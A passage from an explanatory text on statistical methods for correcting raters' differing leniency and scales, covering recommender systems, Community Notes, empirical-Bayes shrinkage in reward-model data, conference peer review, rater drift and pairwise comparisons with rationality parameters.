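The approach closest to the threshold model of Ruth and Sam comes from Koren and Sill, in *Collaborative Filtering on Ordinal User Feedback*, who treat ratings as ordered categories instead of numbers and let every user have their own internal scale. Their method can be built around most existing recommenders. The recommender predicts a score y for how much the user will like the item, and each user u has a threshold t_uk between each grade k and the next. The probability that the user gives grade k or lower is then

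P(rating ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(t_uk − y))

This formula requires no assumption about the distances between stars. Ana's threshold between 4 and 5 would be in the middle of the range of scores, and Ben's threshold between 3 and 4 would be much higher. Under the earlier assumptions for Ruth and Sam (normal distributions, similar films for both users and a correlation of 0.8 between perceived and true quality), a film Ana rates 5 has an expected quality of 0.64, and a film Ben rates 4 has an expected quality of 1.15. Ben has never given a 5, so we can tell from his ratings that his threshold for a 5 is high, but we can't tell how high it is.

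The method also works for feedback that isn't naturally numerical, such as words. Sabek, Yousri and colleagues (2013), in *Intelligent Hybrid Man-Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, used separate thresholds for each user to model how that user rates translations as bad, in need of moderate work, or good. They let each threshold vary randomly from one judgement to the next, to allow for people being a little stricter on some occasions than on others.

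Knyazev and Oosterhuis tested something similar by comparing two versions of their model. One divided the scale into equal intervals, and the other learned the width of each interval for each user and film. Learning the widths increased the share of exact predictions from 31% to 44%, but the root-mean-square error barely fell, from 0.7761 to 0.7759, and the ranking of films became very slightly worse. Learning how people use the stars helped the model predict their exact ratings far more than it helped find films they would like. Some of the gain may not reflect individual habits, because MovieLens users in general choose whole stars much more often than half stars.

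A system has to learn these thresholds from the same ratings it uses to rank the items. Villemaud and colleagues study how much worse it performs than a system that knows the thresholds in advance.

### Clicks and viewing

Most of these comparisons come from a period when recommender systems depended on star ratings. Netflix replaced its stars with thumbs in 2017, and large services now learn much about their users from clicks, purchases and viewing. Such behaviour is plentiful, but Hu, Koren and Volinsky pointed out in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that it provides little evidence of what people dislike, since someone who hasn't watched a film may dislike it or may never have heard of it.

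The corrections for star ratings fail on data that record only what a user chose. If a system records a 1 for every film Ana watches and nothing for the others, her mean is 1, her mean-centered ratings are all 0, her z-scores are undefined, and her percentiles are all tied. To calculate her base rate, the system needs a record of what it showed her as well as what she chose.

Star ratings contain some of the same information, because people choose which films to rate. SVD++, an extension of matrix factorisation that Koren and Bell describe, uses this by giving each film a second list of numbers, y_j. It adds up these lists for all the films a user has rated, whatever the ratings, and divides the sum by the square root of their number. The result becomes part of the user's taste:

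p_u + (1 / √n) · Σ y_j

If Ben has rated 25 films and Ana has rated 400, each film contributes a fifth of its y_j to Ben's profile and a twentieth to Ana's. The division keeps heavy users' profiles from growing too large and gives each choice more weight in the profile of a user with few ratings.

### Dividing a user's influence

Resource-allocation scoring goes further and divides a user's influence on other people's recommendations by the number of items the user has endorsed. It treats users and items as a network that links each user to the items they have endorsed. It recommends films to Carla as follows.

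1. Give one unit of "resource" to each film that Carla has endorsed.
2. Divide each film's unit equally among all the users who endorsed it.
3. Let each user divide what they have received equally among all the films they endorsed.
4. Recommend the films with the largest totals that Carla hasn't seen.

If a rating of 4 or more counts as an endorsement, Ana has endorsed all 16 films she rated and Ben has endorsed only three. Carla has endorsed only the thriller. If we ignore Carla's own share, Ana and Ben each receive half a unit from it. Ana splits hers equally among her 16 films, giving each 1/32 of a unit, and Ben splits his among the three he endorsed, giving each 1/6. So a film that only Ben endorsed scores more than five times as high as one that only Ana endorsed.

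Dividing each user's influence by their number of endorsements is the most literal way to give rare praise more weight, and there is a case for it. The Rasch model gives a strict reader's praise no extra weight when the whole panel has judged an item, but it does when nobody knows who withheld praise. A network of endorsements doesn't record who watched a film and disliked it, so the second case applies. However, the method doesn't estimate how strict anyone is, because the number of endorsements depends on how active people are as well as how easily they give praise. A critic who has endorsed 100 of the 2,000 films she has seen gets less influence per film than a viewer who has endorsed all ten of his.

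The physicist Tao Zhou and colleagues introduced the method in 2007. They tested it on MovieLens data by withholding some of the films that users had endorsed, and it ranked those films higher than a standard neighbour method did. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from limiting the influence of generous users, because step 2 also reduces the influence of popular films by dividing by the number of people who endorsed each film.

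### Leniency in Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, applies user offsets to a different problem. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors from different points of view rate it as helpful. *Community Notes by X* explains that the ratings "not helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "helpful" count as 0, 0.5 and 1. *Understanding Birdwatch*, named after an earlier version of the programme, gives the formula that predicts user u's rating of note n:

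rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The Community Notes model is matrix factorisation in different notation. The rater's offset, i_u, measures leniency, and f_u · f_n measures how well the note fits the rater's viewpoint. A film service uses the whole sum to predict what one user will like, but Community Notes scores a note using only the note's offset, i_n, so praise that the rater's leniency or viewpoint can explain adds little to the score.

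Suppose μ is 0.5, a lenient rater has an offset of 0.3, and a strict rater has an offset of −0.3. If we ignore viewpoint, the algorithm predicts that the lenient rater will give an average note 0.8 and the strict rater will give it 0.2. The next table shows how far each possible rating is from these predictions.

| | "Helpful" | "Not helpful" |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Strict rater | 0.8 | −0.2 |

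A "helpful" rating therefore raises a note's score much less when it comes from a lenient rater, who marks most notes helpful, than from someone who seldom does, but a "not helpful" rating from the lenient rater lowers the score much more. As in the Rasch model, leniency affects the comparison between two notes only if different people rated them.

The correction can't make up for poor judgement. A rater who marks a random half of all notes helpful gets an offset near zero, and this formula gives their ratings the same weight as those of a careful rater with the same base rate. X publishes the algorithm's code and the ratings, so outsiders can check how the current version handles such raters.

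## How many ratings does it take to learn a person's scale?

A recommender system can estimate Ana's leniency because she has rated 16 films. Many raters give only a few ratings, though, and every new rater starts with none. With only a few ratings, a rater's average and base rates are mostly due to chance, and correcting for them can be worse than making no correction.

Suppose raters call 20% of items "excellent" on average. One rater hasn't used the word in her first 4 ratings, and another hasn't used it in his first 100. Both have a raw base rate of zero, so the first "excellent" from either would have infinite surprisal. This is absurd for the rater with 4 ratings, because someone with an average base rate of 20% has a 41% chance of not using the word in 4 ratings. Conversely, a rater whose only rating so far is "excellent" has a raw base rate of 100%, so her next "excellent" would have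 a surprisal of zero.

*Partial pooling*, or shrinkage, avoids both errors by mixing each rater's own record with the average for all raters. For a signal like "excellent", it amounts to adding some imaginary ratings to everybody's record. If this prior information is worth ten ratings, two of the ten are "excellent", and

estimated base rate = (2 + number of "excellent" ratings) / (10 + number of ratings)

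| Record so far | Raw base rate | Estimated base rate | Surprisal of the next "excellent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | undefined | 20% | 2.3 bits |
| 1 "excellent" in 1 | 100% | 27% | 1.9 bits |
| None in 4 | 0% | 14% | 2.8 bits |
| None in 100 | 0% | 1.8% | 5.8 bits |
| 50 in 100 | 50% | 47% | 1.1 bits |

Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model, because it assumes that raters' true base rates follow a beta distribution. The more raters differ, the fewer ratings the prior is worth. If their true base rates have mean m and variance v, the prior is worth m(1 − m)/v − 1 ratings. A prior worth ten ratings corresponds to a standard deviation of 12 percentage points between raters. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the prior would be worth 63 ratings, and the rater with none in 4 would have an estimated rate of about 19%. If it were 20 points, the prior would be worth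 3 ratings and her estimate would fall to 9%.

The estimates remain rough for a rater with few ratings. With a prior worth ten ratings, the true rate for the rater with none in 4 has a 95% chance of being between 2% and 36%. For the rater with none in 100, the range is 0.2% to 5%.

### How much weight a rater's own record deserves

The same idea works for a rater's severity or any other habit that we can express as a number. Let m be the average of the habit over all raters, and x the estimate from one rater's own ratings. The estimate after shrinkage is

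w · x + (1 − w) · m

where w is the weight on the rater's own record. Raters' true habits vary around m with variance τ² (the between-rater variance), and x varies around the rater's true habit with variance V (the sampling variance). The expected squared error of the mixture is then

w²V + (1 − w)²τ²

The first term comes from chance in the rater's record, and the second from pulling an unusual rater towards the average. The error is smallest where its derivative, 2wV − 2(1 − w)τ², equals zero, which gives

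w = τ² / (τ² + V)

With this weight, the error is τ²V / (τ² + V). This is less than both V, the error from trusting the rater's record completely, and τ², the error from ignoring it.

If x is the average of n ratings, each with error variance σ², then V is σ²/n and the weight becomes n / (n + σ²/τ²). The prior therefore counts as much as σ²/τ² ratings, and a rater's own record gets half the weight once it contains that many. Koren and Bell's formula for users' offsets in the Netflix data divides by 10 + n, so it is the same formula with σ²/τ² = 10.

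We don't know τ² in advance, but we can estimate it from the ratings. The raw estimates vary across raters both because the raters differ and because of chance, so we subtract the average sampling variance from the variance of the raw estimates. If the result is negative, we set τ² to zero and give every rater the population average. This approach is called *empirical Bayes* because we estimate the prior from the data.

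### Partial pooling on ratings of AI answers

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested partial pooling on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated language models' answers from 0 to 100. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. Raj first trained one reward model on everyone's preferences, then fitted a line for each rater:

rating = slope × reward + offset + error

The offset measures the rater's leniency, and the slope measures how far apart the rater places a better and a worse answer. Raj shrank each rater's slope and offset towards the population averages with the formula above and left the reward model unchanged. Raj tested this on 1,394 raters who had each given between 6 and 144 ratings, repeatedly withholding a fifth of the ratings and predicting them from the rest.

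| Method | Typical (root-mean-square) error, in points | Change from one shared scale |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's scores, uncorrected | 27.13 | 6.3% worse |
| One slope and offset for everybody | 25.52 | – |
| Separate slope and offset for each rater | 23.73 | 7.0% better |
| Separate slope and offset, with shrinkage | 23.33 | 8.6% better |

Most of the improvement came from fitting each rater separately. Shrinkage added another 0.4 points and beat the separate fits for 77% of raters.

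Shrinkage matters more for raters with few ratings. When Raj limited the number of ratings per rater, the method with shrinkage beat the shared scale once each rater had five ratings, while separate fits needed twenty to match the shared scale. With about three ratings, the method with shrinkage did worse than the shared scale. Raj therefore recommends using the shared scale until a rater has given five ratings.

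Raj estimates that raters' offsets have a variance of about 116 (a standard deviation of 10.8 points) and that the error in a single rating has a standard deviation of 23.5 points. For comparison, the formula then implies that the prior for offsets alone is worth 23.5²/116, or about five ratings.

| Ratings from this rater | Weight on the rater's own record | Error in the offset, own record only | Error in the offset, with shrinkage |
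|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 10.8 points |
| 1 | 0.17 | 23.5 points | 9.8 points |
| 3 | 0.39 | 13.6 points | 8.4 points |
| 5 | 0.51 | 10.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 20 | 0.81 | 5.3 points | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 0.95 | 2.4 points | 2.3 points |

With fewer than five ratings, using a rater's raw offset is worse than assuming the rater is average. In Raj's test, separate fits needed more ratings before they helped because they also had to estimate a slope. In theory, shrinkage should help a little from the first rating, but it made results worse at three ratings. This suggests that the weights were wrong for so few ratings, perhaps because a line through three points can have almost any slope.

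Correcting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, more than fitting a separate slope and offset without shrinkage did. Correcting the slopes alone reduced it by only 0.7%. This agrees with evidence from recommender systems, where subtracting each user's mean gave most of the benefit and dividing by the standard deviation added little.

The offsets may partly reflect how well the conversations went, as well as how each rater uses the scale. PRISM's participants had their own conversations with the models, and a person's ratings within a conversation may be high because that conversation went well. When Raj withheld whole conversations, so that no rating from the same conversation could inform the prediction, the improvement fell from 8.6% to 5.9%. When he used each rater's earlier ratings to predict their later ones, the improvement was 7.6%.

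In PRISM, a new rater's background hardly helps to predict their scale. Raj compared the fitted slopes and offsets with age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English. After he corrected for the number of comparisons, only the link between gender and offset remained significant, and it explained less than 2% of the variance. P-GenRM, which groups users by similarities it learns from their feedback, did better than Raj's method in the test with whole conversations withheld, improving on the shared scale by 8.1%.

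The correction also made predictions worse for 392 of the 1,394 raters, or 28%. Some of this is unavoidable, because shrinkage minimises average error over all raters and pulls a truly unusual rater towards an average that doesn't fit. The pull is strongest for raters with few ratings. Raj warns that if these raters come disproportionately from under-represented groups, the correction will erase real differences in how those groups use the scale, and he recommends checking for this.

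### Why each rater's own ordering stays the same

Raj also proves that his correction can't change which of two answers the model predicts a rater will prefer. Suppose the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, with r₁ higher. After a correction with slope a and offset b, the difference between them is

(a·r₁ + b) − (a·r₂ + b) = a·(r₁ − r₂)

This is positive whenever a is positive, so the first answer stays ahead. The same holds for any correction that preserves the order of scores. In Raj's data, one rater in 1,394 had a slightly negative slope after shrinkage, which would reverse that rater's order. Even so, the share of correctly predicted preferences was 68.3% with both the shared scale and shrinkage.

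The proof applies to one rater at a time. A correction can still change the order of two ratings from different people, as it did for Ana's 5 and Ben's 4, and it can change how large a difference appears. Reward models learn from the size of the gap between two scores as well as its sign. Raj reports that the average training loss on withheld preference pairs fell by 5.7%, although the loss for the median pair hardly changed.

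Raj attributes this improvement to a few raters with unusual offsets. This is puzzling because the offset b cancels in the equation above, so when one person compares two answers, only the slope can affect the loss. If Raj is right, the part of the correction that most improved the predicted ratings does not help with the pairwise comparisons that developers usually train on.

### Where the correction failed

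Raj repeated the test on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Correcting the offsets and slopes together reduced the error by 9.7%. Here, however, correcting either one alone increased the error. This may be because a steeper line needs a lower offset to pass through the same ratings, so changing only one moves the line away from them.

The largest failures came in a test without real raters. HelpSteer2, a public dataset, contains scores for five attributes of each answer, such as coherence and verbosity, but doesn't identify the people who gave them. Raj treated the five attributes as five raters and trained reward models to predict coherence. The correction reduced the error on coherence by 42% when the reward model was built on Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The scores from the Llama and Yi reward models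 varied unusually little, which means small errors in the ratings produce large errors in the estimated slope. Raj doesn't claim to have established that this caused the failures. The test reveals little about differences between people, but it shows that a developer should check the correction again after changing the reward model.

The method also gained almost nothing on MultiPref, where people chose among five ordered grades of preference between two answers. Raj's formula predicts the benefit of shrinkage from a short pilot, using the variances and the number of ratings per rater. It was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets, but for MultiPref it predicted an improvement of 18% and the actual improvement was 0.5%. The formula assumes normally distributed differences and errors, which describes five grades poorly. A model with thresholds for each rater would suit such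 data better, but it has more parameters and so needs more ratings.

### Reviewers with four papers each

Conference reviewers' scales are hard to learn because most reviewers read only a handful of papers. With so few scores from each reviewer, simple normalisation should do harm. Wang and Shah quote John Langford's report that normalising reviewers' scores at ICML 2012 was "significantly harmful". That report need not contradict the results on PRISM.

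Data from the 2014 NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, show why. Its chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, modelled each score, on a scale from 1 to 10, as the sum of the paper's quality, the reviewer's offset and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). Quality had a variance of 1.28, personal opinion 1.27, and the offset only 0.24. The average reviewer scored about four papers.

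Suppose the organisers want to remove the offsets and know only each reviewer's own scores. If they do nothing, the offset leaves an error with a variance of 0.24. Subtracting each reviewer's mean removes the offset, but it also removes the average of the reviewer's honest judgements of those four papers, which has a variance of (1.28 + 1.27)/4, or 0.64. Full normalisation therefore makes the error variance more than two and a half times as large. For example, if a reviewer happened to get four good papers, subtracting the mean would lower the scores of all four.

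The shrinkage formula gives the reviewer's mean a weight of 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.64), or 0.27. Subtracting only 27% of the difference between the reviewer's mean and the overall mean reduces the error variance from 0.24 to 0.17. The weight would reach one half only if the reviewer scored about eleven papers. The organisers can do somewhat better by also using the scores that other reviewers gave the same papers, as severity models do. The gain is limited because, even if they knew every reviewer's offset exactly, the reviewers' personal opinions would remain, and these have more than five times the variance of the offsets.

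NeurIPS has used shrinkage for many years. According to *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014), John Platt introduced a model in 2002 that penalised large offsets, and later organisers replaced the penalty with a prior distribution, which has much the same effect. The organisers showed the area chairs, who oversee the decisions, both the corrected and original scores. For the 2014 conference, two committees separately reviewed the same 166 papers. Their average corrected scores correlated at 0.55, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The correction left a great deal of disagreement, as we would expect from the variances.

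Grant agencies often have more ratings from each reviewer. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) simulates a process like that of the Swiss National Science Foundation, in which 10 reviewers score 80 proposals each, and compares it with a conference where reviewers score 5 papers each. The foundation uses the same kind of offset model as NeurIPS. With the NeurIPS variances, the weight on a reviewer's own mean should be 0.88 after 80 proposals and 0.32 after 5 papers. After 80 proposals, even subtracting the whole mean would leave an error variance of only 0.03.

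Offsets may also be larger for other kinds of judgement. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) fitted this model to people's ratings of reviews instead of papers. The variance of the offsets was 78% of the variance in quality when authors rated the reviews and about 45% for other groups, compared with 19% for papers at NeurIPS 2014. Correcting for offsets should help more when they are this large, unless other sources of error are larger too.

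A long record doesn't help if a reviewer's papers all come from one field. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, examined 50,289 submissions to the conference ICLR and found that papers with the same average score were accepted at different rates depending on their topic. Among papers that scored about 5 in 2026, the acceptance rates of two topics typically differed by 6 percentage points. Reviewers in different fields may use the scale differently, or area chairs may have had good reasons for their decisions that the scores don't reflect. The data can't separate these explanations. Xu and colleagues think that profiles of individual reviewers could help area chairs, but only with enough history and an adjustment for which papers each reviewer received.

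ICML has since adopted a different approach that doesn't need reviewers' rating history. Xu and colleagues report that authors who submit several papers rank their own, and the method adjusts the review scores to agree with that ranking. The method reduced the error in the scores in a 2023 trial, and ICML made it policy in 2026.

### Do people keep the same scale?

All these calculations assume that a rater's scale stays the same. If the rater's habits change, old ratings describe a scale the rater no longer uses, and having more of them doesn't help.

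Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed two reviewers who both scored recordings of an AI job interviewer from the same nine batches over three months. One reviewer was stricter in every batch, but the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is more variation than chance would explain. The gap had no trend over time, so a constant correction was a reasonable approximation. The stricter reviewer had joined partway through the study, and the AI system did not seem to improve in the raw averages. After correction, it improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August.

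The reviewers' scores differed by 1.40 standard deviations for response speed but by only 0.13 for conversation structure, so each criterion needed its own correction. The reviewer who gave lower scores also flagged fewer critical failures. Zhang and Esposito note that comparing the two reviewers can't reveal a change in standards that both reviewers shared.

How often a person uses a rare label can change from one day to the next. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two people labelled examples and could mark them as "annoying". For recent papers, one annotator used this label on 5.6% of examples in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was steady within each batch. The surprisal of "annoying" from this person therefore fell from 4.2 bits to 3.3, and an estimate from the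 first batch would have been out of date by the second.

Researchers can separate such drift from ordinary inconsistency by asking people to rate some items twice. Drift changes ratings mostly in one direction, while random changes go in both directions and average out over many ratings. In the same study, the annotators kept their original label on 61 and 67 of 80 hidden repeats. One changed three items to "annoying" and four away from it, as expected from random inconsistency. The annotator whose base rate had jumped changed two items to "annoying" and none away from it, but two changes are too few to confirm drift.

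Few researchers check how consistently annotators agree with themselves. According to a count cited in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in an archive of language technology research reported this. Recent studies that measured it got very different results.

| Study | What people rated again | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) | 75 pairs of AI answers, after three days | Same answer preferred in 68% |
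| *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) | Techniques of social influence in texts, before and after a period of annotation | Average alpha of 0.44 |
| *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) | AI-generated images, one person, after six months | Weighted kappa of 0.54 |
| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) | Pairs of AI answers in reverse order, after a delay | All within one point on a five-point scale |

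The 32% of pairs outside the 68% are not necessarily reversed preferences, because people could also answer "about the same". People who had first called an answer "much better" chose it again in 74% of cases, compared with 59% for "slightly better". With only ten participants, this difference could be due to chance, but strong preferences are plausibly more stable. Some changes may also be improvements. In the study of social influence, experts agreed with their earlier labels more than non-experts did (0.51 against 0.39), and the paper notes that perfect consistency would have ruled out any learning.

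Inconsistency also affects PRISM, the dataset that Raj used. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, and the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, 36% of the pairs differed by at least 15 points, but some of those prompts did differ in how harmful they were. Among pairs with the same meaning, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

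Raj's formula for the weights uses one error variance for all raters, so it gives too much weight to inconsistent raters' ratings. For a rater whose errors have a standard deviation of 35 points instead of 23.5, the offset prior should be worth about eleven ratings instead of five. Inconsistency may also be related to leniency. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. This could partly be because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They also found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 19% of prompts.

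*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing preference data for changes in a rater's state during the work, which could distort many ratings in the same direction. Averaging the ratings from one session would not remove this distortion, so twenty ratings from one afternoon may reveal less about a person's usual scale than the formula implies.

Ratings also become less informative over time. In Benjamin and colleagues' well-being survey, only 55% of the variance in people's shifts persisted for about seven weeks, so even a perfect measurement of someone's shift should get a weight of 0.55 by then. Six fresh ratings would get the same weight, based on the PRISM figures. The comparison is rough because the two groups did different tasks, but it suggests that a few recent ratings can be as informative as a long record that is two months old.

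## Would comparisons or shared reference items avoid the problem?

Learning a rater's scale takes several ratings, and the result goes out of date. An editor could avoid this by asking a question that doesn't involve the scale, such as which of two stories is better. Suppose two stories have qualities of 0.5 and 1.5, and Ruth and Sam have their original thresholds for "excellent", 0 for Ruth and 1.84 for Sam. Ignoring perceptual error, Ruth calls both stories excellent and Sam calls neither excellent, so the editor can't tell from their ratings which is better. If the editor asks for a comparison, both choose the second story. This works for any rater who gives better items higher scores, regardless of the level or spacing of those scores.

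### Ranking with ratings and with comparisons

In the model of Villemaud and colleagues, each rater approves every item whose quality is above the rater's threshold. Suppose four stories have qualities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If every reader has a threshold of 0.5, they will all approve the same two stories, and the editor can't learn which of the two is better, however many readers there are. But three readers with thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 are enough to rank all four, because the stories then get 0, 1, 2 and 3 approvals.

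To choose those three readers, the editor would have to know their thresholds. Suppose she picks readers at random and their thresholds are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The next reader's threshold then has a 20% chance of falling in each of the three gaps between neighbouring stories. The other 40% of readers approve all the stories or none, so their answers don't help her rank the stories. On average she needs about nine readers (1/0.6 + 1/0.4 + 1/0.2) instead of three.

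Close pairs take many more raters to rank. If two stories have qualities of 0.60 and 0.61, only one reader in a hundred can separate them. Villemaud and colleagues prove that if qualities are random, the expected number of raters needed for a complete ranking is infinite, however few items there are. With two items and evenly distributed qualities and thresholds, two raters have a 50% chance of being enough, but there is a 2% chance that even a hundred are too few. Extreme cases are common enough to make the average infinite.

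They therefore study rankings that are nearly complete. They take the two most different rankings that fit all the ratings and add up how many places each item moves between them. If raters far outnumber items, and thresholds have the same distribution as qualities, this total averages about 2n²/m for n items and m raters. With 100 stories, about 10,000 readers are needed to reduce the total to 2, which means that only the order of two neighbouring stories is still in doubt. Sorting by comparisons takes on the order of n log n comparisons, or fewer than 700 for 100 stories, and one reader who never made a mistake could supply them all.

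The number of readers the editor needs also depends on where their thresholds lie. If the thresholds cover the whole range evenly but all the stories are in the top half, she needs twice as many readers. A finer scale reduces the number. For example, a five-star scale gives each reader four thresholds, so she needs about a quarter as many readers. She also needs far fewer if she only wants to place each story within a few ranks of its true position, because the number of readers then grows only in proportion to the number of stories.

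The model makes comparisons look better than they would be in practice because it assumes that everyone agrees on the order and perceives quality perfectly. Real readers would often disagree about two nearly equal stories, so the editor would have to repeat the closest comparisons many times. Each comparison also requires someone to have read both stories. Still, Villemaud and colleagues cite studies in which comparisons were less biased than ratings, more consistent over time and less mentally demanding.

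### What scores add to rankings

Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that each rater's scores can contain information beyond their order, even if nothing is known about the raters' scales. Many researchers have concluded the opposite. When two reviewers each read one of two papers, there are no rankings to use, but the randomised rule described earlier still beats a coin toss.

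The proof compares the two possible assignments. In Wang and Shah's example, where one reviewer would give the papers 1 and 5 and the other would give them 6 and 8, the better paper's two possible leads can be added and rearranged:

(8 − 1) + (5 − 6) = (5 − 1) + (8 − 6) = 6

The right-hand side adds the gap between the first reviewer's scores for the two papers to the gap between the second reviewer's scores. Both gaps are positive if both reviewers score better papers higher, so the sum of the leads is positive for any pair of scales. If one lead is negative, the other must be positive and larger, so a rule that relies more on larger leads is always right more than half the time.

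Wang and Shah relate the rule to a puzzle that Thomas Cover solved in 1987. Somebody writes down two different numbers and shows you one at random, and you have to guess whether it is the larger. You can beat a coin toss by drawing a random number of your own and guessing "larger" if the number you see is above it. If your number falls between the two, you are always right, and otherwise you are right half the time. Your advantage depends on the probability that your number falls between them, which can be very small.

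The rule's advantage over chance can also be very small, depending on the reviewers' scores. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the two papers 0.80 and 0.81, and a strict one would give them 0.20 and 0.21. The leads are then 0.61 and −0.59, and the rule is right only 50.2% of the time. The theorem guarantees that the rule is right more than 50% of the time, but not by any minimum amount.

The rule also performs badly when the reviewers have no calibration problem. If both report a paper's true quality, picking the higher score is always right. In Wang and Shah's simulation of this case, with qualities between 0 and 1, the randomised rule was right only slightly more than 60% of the time. When one reviewer added a full point to every score, the rule was right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for picking the higher score.

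Wang and Shah consider the case where half the reviewers rate one item and the other half rate another. They prove that neither the mean nor the median is guaranteed to beat a coin toss for all possible scales, however many reviewers there are. For example, one reviewer who adds an enormous number to every score decides which item has the higher mean. Applying the randomised rule to pairs of reviewers and taking a majority vote does beat a coin toss.

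Scores can also improve a longer ranking. When each reviewer scores a pair of items, Wang and Shah start with a ranking that agrees with every reviewer's order, then use the scores to decide the order of neighbouring items where the reviewers' orders don't settle it. If all true rankings are equally likely beforehand, this method beats any that uses the orders alone. In their simulations, however, the improvement shrank as the list grew.

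Villemaud and colleagues point out that these results assume a continuous scale. With only thumbs-up and thumbs-down, a lenient reviewer may approve both papers and a strict one may reject both. The leads are then 1 and −1, so the rule is right exactly half the time. Scores therefore have a guaranteed advantage over rankings only if the scale is fine enough for each reviewer to give the two papers different scores.

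In practice, the case for using scores depends more on what an organiser knows about the reviewers. If reviewers usually differ in severity by about a point, a ten-point lead is strong evidence, and a model of severity can use that lead far more efficiently than a rule designed for every possible scale.

### Differences that remain in comparisons

A comparison shows that one story is better than another but not whether either is worth printing. It also doesn't show how much better the winner is, so a strong preference counts no more than a slight one, as in a majority vote on the two restaurants.

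Reward models recover some of this information from how often people choose one answer over another. As the standard formula has it, a 73% share of the choices means a lead of one point. But the share also depends on how consistently people choose the better answer. Researchers allow for this with a *rationality parameter*, β:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

Comparisons remove differences between raters in severity, but not in discrimination, which is the slope, β, in the extended many-facet models. If answer A is one point better than answer B, a rater with a β of 3 prefers A 95% of the time, and one with a β of 0.3 only 57% of the time. As evidence of which answer is better, one choice by the first rater counts as much as ten by raters like the second.

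Ignoring β also distorts the estimated gaps between answers. Suppose half of a company's raters have a β of 3 and the other half a β of 0.3. Together they prefer an answer with a one-point lead 76% of the time and one with a three-point lead 86% of the time. A reward model fitted with a β of 1 for everyone would estimate leads of about 1.2 and 1.8 points, so the second lead would look one and a half times as large as the first instead of three times.

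Liu and colleagues describe methods that use β to decide which rater to ask about which pair of answers. As with ratings, the most consistent rater isn't always the best choice. If the better answer leads by one point, the rater with a β of 3 provides about 18 times as much Fisher information about the size of the lead as the rater with a β of 0.3. If it leads by three points, the less consistent rater provides about 17 times as much, because the more consistent rater almost always chooses the better answer, whether it leads by three points or ten.

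A single β per rater may be too simple, since someone can be reliable about cooking and unreliable about computer code. According to Liu and colleagues, some newer methods let β vary with the type of question. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, make β depend on rater information such as age or gender. They alternate between updating the reward model with β fixed and updating β with the reward model fixed, much as Dawid and Skene's procedure alternates between the raters' tables and the items.

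The data can't determine the unit of β, because doubling every β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Liu, Lu and Sun solve this by fixing one part of the formula for β in advance. For example, β might be 1 plus an unknown number times the rater's years of education. Their formula also allows β to be negative, which describes raters who tend to choose the worse answer. Such a rater's choice counts in the reward model's training as evidence for the rejected answer.

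This helps if the rater has misread the instructions but is risky if the rater has different tastes. A model with one reward for everybody can fit a minority's preferences only by giving those raters a low or negative β, which may discount their preferences or count them in reverse. Basing β on background also gives careful and careless raters with the same background the same weight. In the PRISM data, Raj found that background explained almost none of the differences in how people used the rating scale, so it may be a poor guide to their consistency too.

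Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β instead. One of their examples describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a bias of this kind, then set

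β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D))

where θ is the probability at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with a D of 0.8 gets a β of 0.05, and one with a D of 0.2 gets 0.95. Because D depends on the choice as well as the question, a rater who answers the Linda question correctly keeps a high weight.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke biases, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. With the weights above, three biased choices initially influence the reward model less than one correct choice does. Language models trained this way chose unbiased answers more often than models trained without the adjustment, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But these questions have correct answers. On matters of taste, a language model that discounts the preferences it classifies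 as biased may partly replace the raters' preferences with its own.

### Reference items that everybody rates

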